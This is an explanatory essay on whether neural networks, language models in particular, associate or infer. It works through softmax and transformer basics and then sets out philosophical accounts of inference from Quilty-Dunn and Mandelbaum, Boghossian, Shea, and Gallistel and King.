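# Association and inference in neural networks: why completing a familiar idiom is not reasoning

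## What does it mean for a network to have learned a transition?

Association and inference are two ways one thought can lead to another. "Salt" brings "pepper" to mind by association, because the two often come together, though nothing about salt implies pepper. Someone who knows that all whales are mammals, and learns that the animal in the bay is a whale, infers that it is a mammal. They could reason the same way about lorries or prime numbers. Since Locke and Hume, philosophers and later psychologists have disputed how much of thinking is association. The dispute now extends to artificial neural networks, which acquire their abilities from examples, much as associationists supposed that minds do. The largest of them produce text that reads like reasoning. When a language model, a network that continues text, completes "every cloud has a silver" with "lining", the step looks much like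 the one from salt to pepper. It is harder to say whether all of its steps are like that, and the answer depends partly on how such networks work.

### Weights, activations and training

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result, called the unit's activation, goes on to the next layer. After training, the weights stay the same whatever the input, so they hold what the network has learned. The activations last only while the network processes a particular input, such as a picture or sentence, and reflect what it is doing with that input.

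An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and produces a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "lorry". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first layers of an image network might come to detect edges and basic shapes, and how deeper layers combine these to pick out faces or objects. The network acquires these detectors through training, without engineers writing them. A language model takes a text and produces a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its tokens also come from a fixed list, so it is in effect a classifier with a very large set of labels. Teaching slides from Stanford University show how a language model can also be used as an ordinary classifier, by giving it the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is" and comparing the probabilities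 of "positive" and "negative" as the next word.

Training sets the weights. The network makes a prediction, and a formula compares it with the right answer, which for a language model is the token that came next in some passage. The formula gives a number, called the loss, that is larger the worse the prediction was. Backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. Afterwards they usually adjust the model further, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer, which also changes the weights.

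In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) give the toy case of a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The model will produce "furiously" after "sleep". If it is then trained on all of Wikipedia, where that pair hardly occurs, its weights shift until it produces something like "peacefully" instead.

A learned disposition is a network's tendency, due to its weights, to give a certain output for a certain range of inputs. A transition is the event of moving from one state or representation to another, such as from a phrase to its next word. A network has learned a transition when its weights produce that move whenever a suitable input arrives. The main difficulty is specifying which inputs are suitable, since a disposition might cover one phrase and its near variants, or every sentence of a certain form.

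### From scores to a word

Suppose that after "every cloud has a silver" a model gives "lining" a score of 9, "spoon" 4 and "coin" 3, and that these are the only candidates. (The numbers are invented, and a real model scores its entire vocabulary.) A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

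p(token) = e^(score of that token) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

| Next token | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| lining | 9 | 8,103.1 | 99.1% |
| spoon | 4 | 54.6 | 0.7% |
| coin | 3 | 20.1 | 0.2% |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. A lead of 5 points makes "lining" about 148 times as probable as "spoon", and adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The program that runs the model can then take the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Before softmax, the program divides the scores by a setting called temperature. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across tokens, so at a temperature of 2, "lining" would fall to about 88%. Changing the temperature does not change the weights.

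The same example shows how training changes the scores. Suppose all three scores are 0 before training, so each token has a probability of one third. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, here −ln(1/3), or about 1.10. The slope of this loss with respect to each score is the token's probability minus its target, which is 1 for "lining" and 0 for the other two. The slope is therefore −2/3 for "lining" and 1/3 for each of the others. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it adjusts the weights to raise the score of "lining" and lower the other two. When the probability of "lining" reaches 99.1%, the loss is about 0.009 and the slopes are close to 0, so further adjustments are small.

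Softmax treats the score of 9 for "lining" the same way whether the network holds something like a stored phrase or worked the word out in some way. A probability of 99% is therefore not evidence that the network used reasoning to choose the word.

By contrast, the text "all blickets are daxes; Tom is a blicket; so Tom is a" has no familiar continuation. The next word should be "dax", but "blicket" and "dax" are nonsense words, so the answer has to come from the arrangement of the premises rather than from a stored phrase. If the two nouns are swapped throughout, the right answer becomes "blicket", and if they are replaced with two new nonsense words, it changes again. A procedure that works for all these cases would find the class that Tom belongs to, find the premise about everything in that class, and take the answer from that premise, whatever the nouns are.

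A model that answers "dax" need not have followed the inference. "Dax" is also the only nonsense noun that occurs just once in the text, and a crude tendency to produce such a noun would give the right answer both here and after the exchange. It would fail only if someone added an irrelevant premise such as "all wugs are feps". A model could also complete "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; so Socrates is" in the same way that it completes the idiom about clouds, because the argument, though valid in form, is among the most quoted lines in logic.

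### What happens in a transformer

For "dax" to score highly after "so Tom is a", information from the first premise has to reach the end of the text. Most leading models now do this with the transformer, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, adds information about the token's position, and sends all the positions through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

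Attention moves information between positions. From the numbers at each position the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are themselves lists of numbers. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the results into shares with softmax, and brings over a mixture of the values in those proportions. In symbols, with the queries, keys and values stacked into the tables Q, K and V, and d the length of a key:

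Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

In a language model, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, since otherwise the network could copy the next token during training instead of predicting it. The weights that produce queries and keys are fixed after training, but the attention shares depend on the text. The final position in the blicket example can therefore take information from "daxes", and in another sentence from whatever is in the corresponding place. This makes it possible in principle for a network to use a procedure that doesn't depend on particular nouns, but it doesn't show that training ever produces one.

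The feed-forward part, a small network, then transforms what each position holds. Vaswani and colleagues describe it as applied to "each position separately and identically", so it moves nothing from one position to another. Both parts add their results to what the position already contains. The original model had six such layers in each of its two halves and 512 numbers at each position. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into scores for the next token.

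To produce more than one token, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, stresses that each round applies the same function, which takes a text of limited length and returns probabilities for the next token. If "sat" is the most probable continuation of "The cat", and the program always picks the most probable token, it produces the same sentence whether it starts from "The cat" or "The cat sat". The text so far is the only thing carried over between rounds that the network could not recompute. A paragraph of output therefore takes many steps from text to token, and each step is a long computation through many layers.

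### Three things called association

The claim that a system which learns from co-occurring words can only associate is ambiguous, because "association" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* distinguishes them. Association can be a way of learning, as when Pavlov's dogs repeatedly heard a bell as meat powder arrived, until the bell alone made them salivate. It can be a stored link, such that activating one representation activates another directly, with no rule in between. It can also be a kind of transition, in which one thought leads to another because of such links and not because of the thoughts' form. In the encyclopedia's example, someone passes from "this coffee shop is cold" to "Russia should annex Idaho", perhaps only because that person links Idaho with cold.

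The same experience can produce either an association or a conditional belief. A child whose father makes dinner every time he comes home may acquire a bare link between father and dinner, but may just as well acquire the belief that if daddy is home, dinner will come soon. Unlike the link, the belief has an "if" and a "then", and it can serve as a premise. Training a network by correcting its prediction errors clearly resembles associative learning. In Rescorla and Wagner's well-known psychological model of conditioning, learning also depends on the gap between what an animal expects and what happens. But the resemblance is in how the network's weights are learned, which is a separate matter from what they do with a new text.

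The encyclopedia also applies the word to the material that carries out a mental process. A network of weighted connections is associative in this sense almost by definition. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that language models, if they think at all, probably think only by association. They do not base their argument on the wiring, because they grant that associative wiring does not make every process that runs on it associative.

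The idea of a stored link needs adjusting before it can be applied to language models. In *Non-Inferential Transitions* (2019), Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend the view that associative links are symmetric, so that pepper should evoke salt as readily as salt evokes pepper. Next-token prediction runs one way, from "silver" to "lining". The order of learning could explain this asymmetry, as psychologists say it does in people who always hear "salt and pepper" in that order, but the asymmetry is still a reason not to picture the weights as a set of two-way links. Dacey would go further. In *Rethinking associations in psychology* (2016), he treats "association" as an abstract filler term for a causal relation between representations, not the name of one mechanism. If he is right, to call the step to "lining" associative is to say that one state caused another without saying how.

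### Two questions

The word "inference" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it usually means running a model after training. Bengio and colleagues define it as an AI generating outputs from an input by applying what it learnt in training. By that definition, a classifier performs inference when it labels a photograph "cat", and a language model performs it in both the silver lining and the blicket examples. Statisticians use the word for generalising from a sample. Højer would like researchers to speak of inference instead of reasoning in language models because the word has fewer psychological connotations. That may be good advice for engineers, but it cannot settle whether a model moves from premises to a conclusion as the person watching the whale does. Gottlieb and colleagues note that part of their question is whether what engineers call "inference" really is inference.

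This philosophical sense raises two questions about a network. One is whether a single learned step, such as moving from a text to its next token, is an inference. The other is whether a system made of such steps can reason.

Knowing whether a system's parts work by association or inference does not settle which of these the whole system does. A schoolchild doing long multiplication recalls from memory that 7 times 8 is 56, but the whole procedure gives the product of numbers the child has never seen together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of those who hold that thinking is computation over structured symbols also believe that the brain is an associative network that carries out this computation. Conversely, Gottlieb and colleagues point out that the early visual system makes inferences to resolve ambiguous signals from the eyes, though nobody thinks that a person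 infers whenever she sees a cup.

The distinction between a single step and a sequence of steps matters in practice for language models, because many of them now produce a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer and serves as further input. Showing that one step is mere recall does not show that a thousand steps in sequence amount to recall. It is also possible for a model to produce a correct thousand-step solution without this establishing that any single step was an inference. To establish that, one would first need an account of what an inference is.

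## What makes a transition an inference rather than an association?

Many philosophers begin with justification. They treat an inference as the kind of step by which good grounds for the premises can become good grounds for the conclusion, so they concentrate on careful, conscious reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, begin with psychology. They ask what kind of mental event an inference is, good or bad, and how experiments could distinguish it from an association. On their account, an inference is a step that follows a logical rule built into the thinker's mind, even if the thinker doesn't know the rule or notice the step.

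One of their examples is a reader so absorbed in Descartes that she does not consciously hear the front door open and close. A moment later she believes her roommate is home. She may simply associate the sound with the roommate. But suppose the roommate is rarely there, a nosy landlord opens the door more often, and the reader knows the landlord is abroad. Association alone should then make her think of the landlord. Her belief that the roommate is home suggests that she unconsciously used what she knew about the landlord's trip.

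There is experimental evidence too. Reverberi and colleagues showed people a conditional, such as "if there's a 3 then there's an 8", for 2.5 seconds. They then flashed its first half for 50 milliseconds between two masks, too briefly for anyone to see it consciously. The flash made the second half easier to process, but flashing the second half did not make the first half easier to process. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that the conditional had already brought both halves to mind, so familiarity alone should have helped in both directions. In another experiment they cite, Handley and colleagues asked people to judge arguments either by whether the conclusion followed or by whether it was believable. When the two conflicted, as in a valid argument that a feather is heavy, people judged believability more slowly and less accurately. The conflict hardly affected their judgements of logic,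 which suggests that people check logical form automatically.

### The three conditions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the basic case a bare inferential transition. A move from state A to state B is one if:

1. A and B are discursive, which means that, like sentences, they consist of separate parts with meanings of their own;
2. the system has a built-in rule, and A fits the rule's "if" part and B its "then" part because of their constituent structure, the way their parts go together;
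3. no other factor intervenes to cause the move.

The sentence "Bananas are often yellow" is structured because there is a right way to divide it into constituents. These are "bananas", "are" and "often yellow", and "often yellow" divides again into two words. Pieces such as "bana" and "nas a" mean nothing. A photograph of a banana has no right division, because each piece still shows part of the scene wherever it is cut. Pictures therefore have parts but no constituents, so a rule about constituents cannot apply to them.

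The condition about rules does most of the work. Take the rule that logicians call modus ponens: from F(x), and if F(x) then G(x), move to G(x). Here x stands for any thing, and F and G for any properties. *Non-Inferential Transitions* has two examples on unrelated subjects:

| Part of the rule | Weather | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| F(x) | The weather is bad | The apple is wax |
| If F(x) then G(x) | If the weather is bad, then the game is cancelled | If the apple is wax, then the apple is inedible |
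| G(x) | The game is cancelled | The apple is inedible |

(Strictly, the weather example fits the looser pattern "P; if P then Q; so Q", because its subject changes to the game.) Nothing in the rule refers to weather or wax, so it would work equally well on blickets. Only the meanings of logical words such as "if", "not" and "and" matter. A mind without such a general rule would need separate rules for bad weather and wax apples.

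Many rules are not general in this way. For example, a system could have a fixed routine that moves from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet." If the methods that weaken associations had no effect on this routine, it would not be an association. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would not call it an inference either, because its rule is specifically about rain and streets.

*Non-Inferential Transitions* suggests that a good deal of mental life falls into this middle ground. People take longer to compare two pictures of an object when the difference in angle is larger, as though they were turning a mental image through every position in between. The paper explains the delay by supposing that each orientation has its own rule, which leads only to the neighbouring orientation. With a general rule, the mind could jump straight to the angle it needed.

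The account also excludes some steps that look like good inferences. A red apple must be coloured, but "x is red, so x is coloured" is not valid in virtue of its form, since it can fail when other properties replace "red" and "coloured". According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, someone infers that the apple is coloured only if she also has the thought that red things are coloured and uses it as a premise, reasoning by modus ponens. If she skips that thought, she has only associated the two, perhaps because she once made the inference so often that an association took its place. They present this as a prediction of their theory, not as an experimental result. It is not obvious that these are the only two possibilities. If a system could have a fixed routine that takes it from rain to wet streets, it could presumably have one that takes it from red to coloured.

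Reasoning to a probable conclusion fits even less easily. They suggest that it also works on structured thoughts, with extra machinery for calculating probabilities, but they rely on other researchers for the details.

### Why a built-in rule is not a tendency

In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense, a system has a built-in rule if a thought that fits the "if" part always leads, other things being equal, to a thought that fits the "then" part. The rule need not exist anywhere in the system as a sentence. They describe such rules as "built into the architecture", which could mislead machine learning readers, who use "architecture" to mean a network's layout. Their definition concerns what a system would do, regardless of where the rule came from, so a rule that training put into a network's weights could qualify.

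The phrase "other things being equal" allows for only certain kinds of interference. Memory limits or brain damage can stop a built-in rule from working, but a contrary wish cannot. Someone who wants a promotion and believes that flattery would get her one may still decide against it because she would lose her friends' respect. Nothing similar can happen with modus ponens. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it hard to imagine a person who attends to "p" and "if p then q" without distraction and decides not to conclude q.

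This is why they deny that having a rule is just a matter of usually conforming to it. People with Broca's aphasia may keep their knowledge of English although brain damage prevents them from producing sentences. Similarly, a mind could have modus ponens built in but rarely follow it because something keeps interfering. A system can also match a rule's outputs without having the rule. Suppose someone eats a banana every morning and spends her evenings thinking about breakfast. Through repetition, the thought "I will eat a banana tomorrow" comes to trigger "I will eat something yellow tomorrow". The second thought does follow, given what bananas are like, but no logical rule produced it. In the same way, a network could answer "dax" in the blicket example through a crude preference for a nonsense noun that occurs only once.

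We therefore cannot tell from success rates alone whether a system has a rule; we also need to know why it fails. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count a mistake as a performance error only if another system interrupted the process or something at a lower level, such as the neural level, caused it. They imagine a thinker who normally follows modus ponens but who, after a blow to the head at the right moment, concludes "Bob Dylan is Jesus". The blow explains the conclusion, so we need not credit the thinker with a rule that has a clause about blows to the head.

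This line is harder to draw in a neural network, because the same multiplications and additions produce both right and wrong answers. Unless researchers found a separate process that interfered, they would have little reason to think that a network that often fails has learned the general rule.

Even if people made no errors, the evidence would not always show which rule they follow. *Non-Inferential Transitions* describes "modus schmonens", which differs from modus ponens only for sentences too long for any human to think. No human thought could distinguish the two, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that people have both rules equally.

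### Bad inferences

None of this requires an inference to be a good one. The philosopher Paul Boghossian, who disagrees with much of this account, agrees on this point. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019), he sets out to describe inference "even when it is unjustified". The premises may be false, as when someone who believes that all birds can fly concludes that penguins can.

The rule may also be unreliable. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open whether the logic of human thought is respectable. One rule they try out is that if x is an AN, where A is an adjective and N is a noun, then x is an N. It leads from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", but it would also lead from "this is a fake gun" to the false conclusion "this is a gun". A thinker with this rule would still have reached that conclusion because of how the premise is constructed, so the step would meet all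 three conditions.

Some illogical steps, however, are not inferences at all. Someone who thinks "if P then Q" and "not Q" should conclude "not P". But if she strongly associates "not Q" with P, she may think P instead. Because an association produced that thought, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do not count it as a botched inference. So whether an answer is right or wrong is a poor guide to what kind of step produced it.

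### The tortoise's regress

Boghossian (2012) thinks that an inference requires more than a built-in rule. In *What is inference?*, he describes waking up and recalling that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. In his view, a person who makes this inference must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. Philosophers call this the taking condition.

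In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) imagines a depressive in the style of Woody Allen who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The step depends on what both thoughts are about. For Boghossian, though, it is not an inference, because the man does not treat his fun as a reason to believe in the suffering. Nobody could accuse him of reasoning badly, and Boghossian wants a concept of inference on which people are responsible for the quality of their inferences.

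The taking condition faces a problem that Lewis Carroll posed in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. In a version that uses the rain example instead of Carroll's triangle, the tortoise accepts that it rained and that if it rained, the streets are wet, but asks why it should conclude that the streets are wet. Achilles replies that if those two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this as a third premise and asks why it should draw the conclusion from the three. Achilles needs a fourth premise, then a fifth. If using premises always required accepting a further premise about what they support, nobody could conclude anything.

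Boghossian sees two places where such a regress could begin. First, thinkers might have to infer that their premises support the conclusion, and that inference would need its own taking. He answers that in basic cases they instead have a vivid intellectual impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Second, the regress could begin when they use the taking, since moving from "these premises support that conclusion" to the conclusion looks like one more inference. He responds with the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. He argues that this general intention guides the stroke without any inference.

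Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, finds the tennis example unconvincing because the player must also believe that the ball is coming to his left, and the step from that belief and the general intention to a backhand has the form of an inference. Smithies also thinks the taking condition is too demanding for ordinary thinkers. A toddler who hears the front door and says "Dada!" seems to have inferred who is there, though she probably has no concept of one claim supporting another. Boghossian responds that in quick, unreflective inferences the taking is tacit. Smithies doubts that a tacit state is enough, because Boghossian stopped the regress by appealing to conscious impressions, and a tacit state is not a conscious impression.

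Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum avoid the regress differently. For them, a built-in rule is a fact about how the system moves from the thoughts it has, not a further premise, so the system does not need to believe the rule or use another rule to apply it. A tortoise with modus ponens built in would come to think that the streets are wet once it had both premises in mind, whatever it then told Achilles. They argue that a built-in rule also does much of what Boghossian wanted taking to do, since it explains why the thinker reached that conclusion, whereas no logical rule explains the depressive's conclusion. They call this implicit taking. It does not show that the thinker is responsible for the conclusion, and their account deliberately leaves such questions aside.

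Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also recognise a fuller kind of inference, the rich inferential transition, which is a step the thinker is disposed to endorse. Suppose a logician rejects modus ponens, although her mind still has the rule built in. She will move from "apples are red" and "if something is red then it is coloured" to "apples are coloured", but unlike most people she will not endorse the step. To be disposed to endorse a step is to be disposed to form the thought "F(x), therefore G(x)". Someone can accept "if F(x) then G(x)" without believing F(x), but the thought with "therefore" presents both F(x) and G(x) as true and the first as support for the second. Even a rich transition can be unconscious. In both kinds of inference, the built-in rule produces the conclusion, so the thinker does not decide to draw it.

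### Links without logic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how psychologists detect the stored links behind associations. In a lexical decision task, people say as quickly as they can whether a string of letters is a word. If someone who has just read "mouse" is quicker to recognise "cursor" than "toaster", the concept of a mouse has presumably activated the concept of a cursor.

An associative link between concepts is not a claim. Someone in whom "toucan" activates "green" need not think that toucans are green. Links among "Audrey", "wronged" and "Max" would not distinguish the thought that Audrey wronged Max from the thought that Max wronged Audrey. According to *Non-Inferential Transitions*, negation does not block these links either, so the thought "that is not a brown cow" activates every link that "brown" and "cow" have. The sentence "Ants are bugs" even activates the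 concept of a microphone, although "bugs" clearly means insects there.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's claim that associative links are symmetric rests on this lack of structure. If a link is only the tendency of two concepts to become active together, nothing in it could give it a direction. The evidence seems to count against this claim. "Ulterior" leads to "motive" more quickly than "motive" leads to "ulterior". Part of the reason may be that "motive" has many more links, so its activation spreads across more concepts. But "salt" and "pepper" may have roughly the same number of links, and the order in which people hear them still appears to matter. Some early associationists, such as Thorndike, accepted one-way links, but then had to explain why people who learn a pair of words in one order usually also acquire some connection in the other direction.

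*Non-Inferential Transitions* defends symmetry by attributing the asymmetry to something other than the link. One suggestion, which Asch and Ebenholtz made in 1962, is that people in these experiments practise recalling only the second word of each pair, so that word is easier to recall whatever the link is like. Another is that people store "ulterior motive" as a whole phrase with its own word order, and that "ulterior" calls up this phrase while "motive" does not. The faster direction would then depend partly on a linguistic structure that is not an association. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they make symmetry hard to test, because a defender can usually attribute an asymmetry to some other structure.

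The dispute also affects how to interpret the subliminal experiment. If associations can run one way, reading "if there's a 3 then there's an 8" might create a one-way link from 3 to 8, which would produce the same results without any logical rule. The experiment is stronger evidence of a logical rule to people who think associations always run both ways, or who doubt that a single reading could create such a link.

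### Extinction, counterconditioning and lutefisk

Associations and inferences should also differ in what can change them. Extinction weakens an association by presenting one of the pair without the other, as when an experimenter keeps ringing Pavlov's bell but brings no food. Counterconditioning changes the link between a concept and a good or bad feeling, as when someone who likes ducks repeatedly encounters them alongside something unpleasant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only these two methods can alter an association. Explaining to someone that salt has nothing to do with pepper will not break her association between them, and neither will offering her $50,000 to stop making it.

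An association can persist despite evidence that would normally stop an inference. In an example from Mandelbaum and Millière (2025), someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and vomits, and afterwards its smell makes her feel sick. She still feels sick at the smell after learning that the lutefisk was covered in poison and the fish itself was not to blame. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum contrast this with a person who discovers that bananas are really red and that she has been the victim of an elaborate prank. She will normally stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana.

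This test can change how psychologists classify a mental state. Social psychologists have usually treated implicit attitudes, the likes and dislikes that show up in indirect tests, as associations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research in which people formed a negative attitude towards a man after reading that he had broken into a building and appeared to ransack it. When they learned that he had gone in to save people from a fire, the attitude immediately became positive. Reversing a mere association should have taken many rounds of counterconditioning, so the attitude was probably something more.

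Failed extinction is harder to interpret. Extinction may leave the old link intact and add a stronger one that masks it, which would explain why fears that seemed gone sometimes return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Associationist Theories of Thought* adds that extinction does not work very well on learned likes and dislikes. In principle, a link that no amount of extinction or counterconditioning could affect would not be an association, but no experiment can try every amount. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum came to treat the test only as a useful measure. In *Non-Inferential Transitions* they argue that a step is associative because of the stored link behind it, and that resistance to reasons is a sign of such a link.

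### The silver lining, condition by condition

Suppose that a language model completes "every cloud has a silver" with "lining" only because it has learned that wording. It is hard to say whether this step is between discursive states. The English text has constituents, but the condition concerns the model's internal states. These are lists of numbers, and researchers dispute whether such lists have constituents in the required sense. "Lining" is also not a complete thought. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open whether a step between fragments, such as from "brown cow" to "cow", can be an inference, so the completion does not clearly fail this condition.

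Completing a familiar idiom fails the condition about rules. "Every drawer has a wooden" has the same grammatical structure as "every cloud has a silver", but "lining" would be an odd way to continue it. The grammar makes a noun likely, but thousands of nouns would fit. To pick out "lining", a rule would have to mention the words of the idiom, much as the routine about rain mentions rain. One could describe the model as following a more general rule, "find the stored phrase that matches and continue it", which would work for any idiom. This is not a rule of logic, because what comes next would still depend on which phrases the model had stored.

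The completion meets the remaining condition, since nothing intervenes between the text and "lining" unless the program happens to draw an improbable word at random. But without a logical rule, it is not a bare inferential transition, and therefore not a rich one either.

Boghossian would also deny that the completion is an inference, but his reason applies to every step a machine takes. He excludes machines because people do not hold them responsible for their reasoning, though they might hold the designers or users responsible. He would therefore also deny that the network inferred "dax" in the blicket example, however it arrived at that answer. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, that step would be an inference if the network had structured states and a built-in rule that applied to them. Smithies thinks of inference as basing one belief on others, so for him much would depend on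 whether a language model has beliefs. The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends a rival account on which inference does not require logical form.

It does not follow that the completion is an association. Like an association, it depends on past exposure and not on logic. But next-token prediction runs only from "silver" to "lining", so if associations must be symmetric, the completion is at best an impure case. It may be closer to "ulterior motive", which depends partly on a stored phrase that is not an association. If associations can run one way, the completion is a very clear example. The extinction test might settle the question, but first we would need to know what counts as extinction, and what counts as giving reasons, for a language model.

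## What is a content-specific mapping, and what do image classifiers show about it?

It is unclear what extinction or giving reasons would mean for a neural network, but computational steps also differ in what makes them reliable. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, calls a step content-specific if it is faithful to content only because of the particular contents at its input and output. A non-content-specific step applies one procedure that is reliable whatever the contents are.

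A step is "faithful" here if it leads from truth to truth. A valid argument guarantees this, since its conclusion must be true if its premises are. An image classifier does not guarantee it, but after training its labels are likely to be correct, and Shea counts that as faithful too. A classifier that goes from a certain arrangement of shapes, textures and colours to the label "cat" is usually right because cats look like that. If it went from the same arrangement to "lorry", it would usually be wrong.

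### Trains, meerkats and Fido

If a step is content-specific, the right way to handle one kind of input is a poor guide to the right way to handle another. Shea uses this as a test. Knowing exactly which images a classifier should label "train" tells someone almost nothing about which images it should label "cherry". But someone who knows that a system should respond to "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man" with "Socrates is mortal" also knows how it should respond to "All meerkats are skittish, Oleg is a meerkat", and to every other argument of that form.

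A non-content-specific step can still be about something. Another of Shea's examples is "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies." This argument is about sparrows, Abe and flying, and contains no placeholders. It is non-content-specific because a thinker would carry it out in the same way if it were about robins. In algebra, someone who concludes from (x − 1)² = x² − 2x + 1 that 2x = x² + 1 − (x − 1)² is working with a variable and does not even need to know what x is. Variable binding, which attaches a particular item to a role for the duration of a task, is therefore one way to make a step non-content-specific, but Shea does not think it is the only way.

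The same thought can take part in both kinds of step. Someone who thinks "Fido is a dog" might recall that dogs bark and conclude that Fido barks. That is the sparrow argument with different words. But a person with enough experience of dogs might go directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks", without the thought that dogs bark. The direct step is content-specific. It works for Rex as well as Fido, and for any number of other dogs, but it is no help in deciding whether parrots fly. (Some philosophers would still call it an inference, a "material" one, which is good because of its content and not its form.)

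Shea suggests that an association, as a kind of computation, is the same thing as a content-specific step. This is broader than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's use of the word. The fixed routine from rain to wet streets is clearly content-specific, but it need not be an association in their sense. Completing "every cloud has a silver" from stored wording is also content-specific, whether or not associative links must run both ways. A program that measures the distance between any two points on a map is non-content-specific, though it draws no logical conclusion. So a step can work the same way for any content without being an inference in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense.

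### The argument for a difference in kind

Shea's case that memorised mappings differ in kind from rules can be set out in six steps:

1. A memorised mapping is reliable because of facts about particular contents. "Train" is the right label for certain pictures because trains look like that.
2. Knowing one of these facts is little help with the others, so the system has to learn each part of the mapping separately.
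3. A rule is reliable because of how its premises and conclusion are related, and this relation holds whatever the premises are about.
4. Anyone who knows how to apply the rule correctly in one case therefore knows how to apply it in every case of the same form.
5. A memorised mapping can grow to cover more cases, but each part of it is still reliable only because of its own contents.
6. So memorised mappings and rules differ in why they are reliable, and not only in how many cases they cover.

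The weakest step is the claim that the parts of a mapping have little to do with one another. A network that has learned to ignore dim lighting when it recognises trains has learned something that will also help it recognise cherries. Shea allows for this by saying that the claim holds "to a first approximation", and he describes some operations in language models as "relatively" non-content-specific. His test therefore gives answers in degrees, although the phrase "only because" in his definition suggests a sharp line.

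We also cannot use this argument to predict what further training will do. Adding to a memorised mapping never turns it into a rule, but training might replace the mapping with a rule that gives the same outputs.

### Too many histories to memorise

A memorised mapping can be impractical even where it would be reliable, as the psychologist C. R. Gallistel and Adam King argue in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2010). Suppose an animal at a lone pine should turn left only if some fruit it saw elsewhere, days ago, was nearly ripe. If the animal can remember the past only by changing how it responds, it has to be ready in advance for every history that matters, much as a table needs a line for every entry that someone might look up. Shea quotes Gallistel and King's phrase for this difficulty, the "infinitude of the possible".

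The numbers grow quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 10 positions, the number of possible sequences is

50,000¹⁰ = 5¹⁰ × 10⁴⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁴⁶,

or about 10 to the power 47. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, so there are more than 10³⁵ such sequences for each of its weights. An eleventh position would multiply the number of sequences by another 50,000.

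Many histories require the same response, and a network can treat these alike, so it does not necessarily need 10⁴⁷ separate responses. For example, there are ten billion strings of ten digits, but a machine that adds up the digits only has to keep track of a running total between 0 and 90. The large number matters more for a task such as repeating any ten tokens in order, where every sequence needs a different answer. A machine could do this by writing each token into one of ten slots and then reading the slots back, using the same procedure for every sequence. Sixteen bits are enough to pick out one token from 50,000, so the ten slots need only 160 bits. Those bits can be in more than 10⁴⁷ different states, so a small memory can represent any of the sequences, but learning a separate response for each would be impractical.

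Gallistel and King also point out that a calculation on ten numbers can be broken into a series of calculations on two. To add ten numbers, a machine can add the first two, then add the third to the result, and so on. It cannot work on one number at a time, because addition needs two numbers together. The machine must therefore have access to the earlier result at each stage.

Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, finds the same need in birds. Western scrub jays hide food in more than 30,000 places and return for it weeks or months later. If a jay can set a course from any hiding place to any other, 30,000 places give about 900 million possible courses, though Gallistel puts the number at around 10¹⁰. It is hard to believe that the bird has a separate circuit for each course. It would need only one procedure for all of them if it could subtract the coordinates of its current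 location from those of its destination. For example, the course from a cache 3 kilometres east and 4 north of the nest to one 10 east and 1 north is 7 east and 3 south.

### What a readable memory adds

To do the subtraction, the jay must store a location and later retrieve it as a number. Computer scientists call this kind of storage read/write memory. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* describes the standard theoretical example, the Turing machine, as having a limited number of internal states and a tape on which it can store and recover symbols.

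A unit in a neural network receives an incoming signal already multiplied by the connection weight. If it receives 6, the signal could have been 2 and the weight 3, or the signal 6 and the weight 1. Gallistel concludes that there is no way for the unit to calculate the weight from what it receives. Even a weight that happened to equal the distance to some food could therefore only affect how the network responds, not supply that distance to a later calculation.

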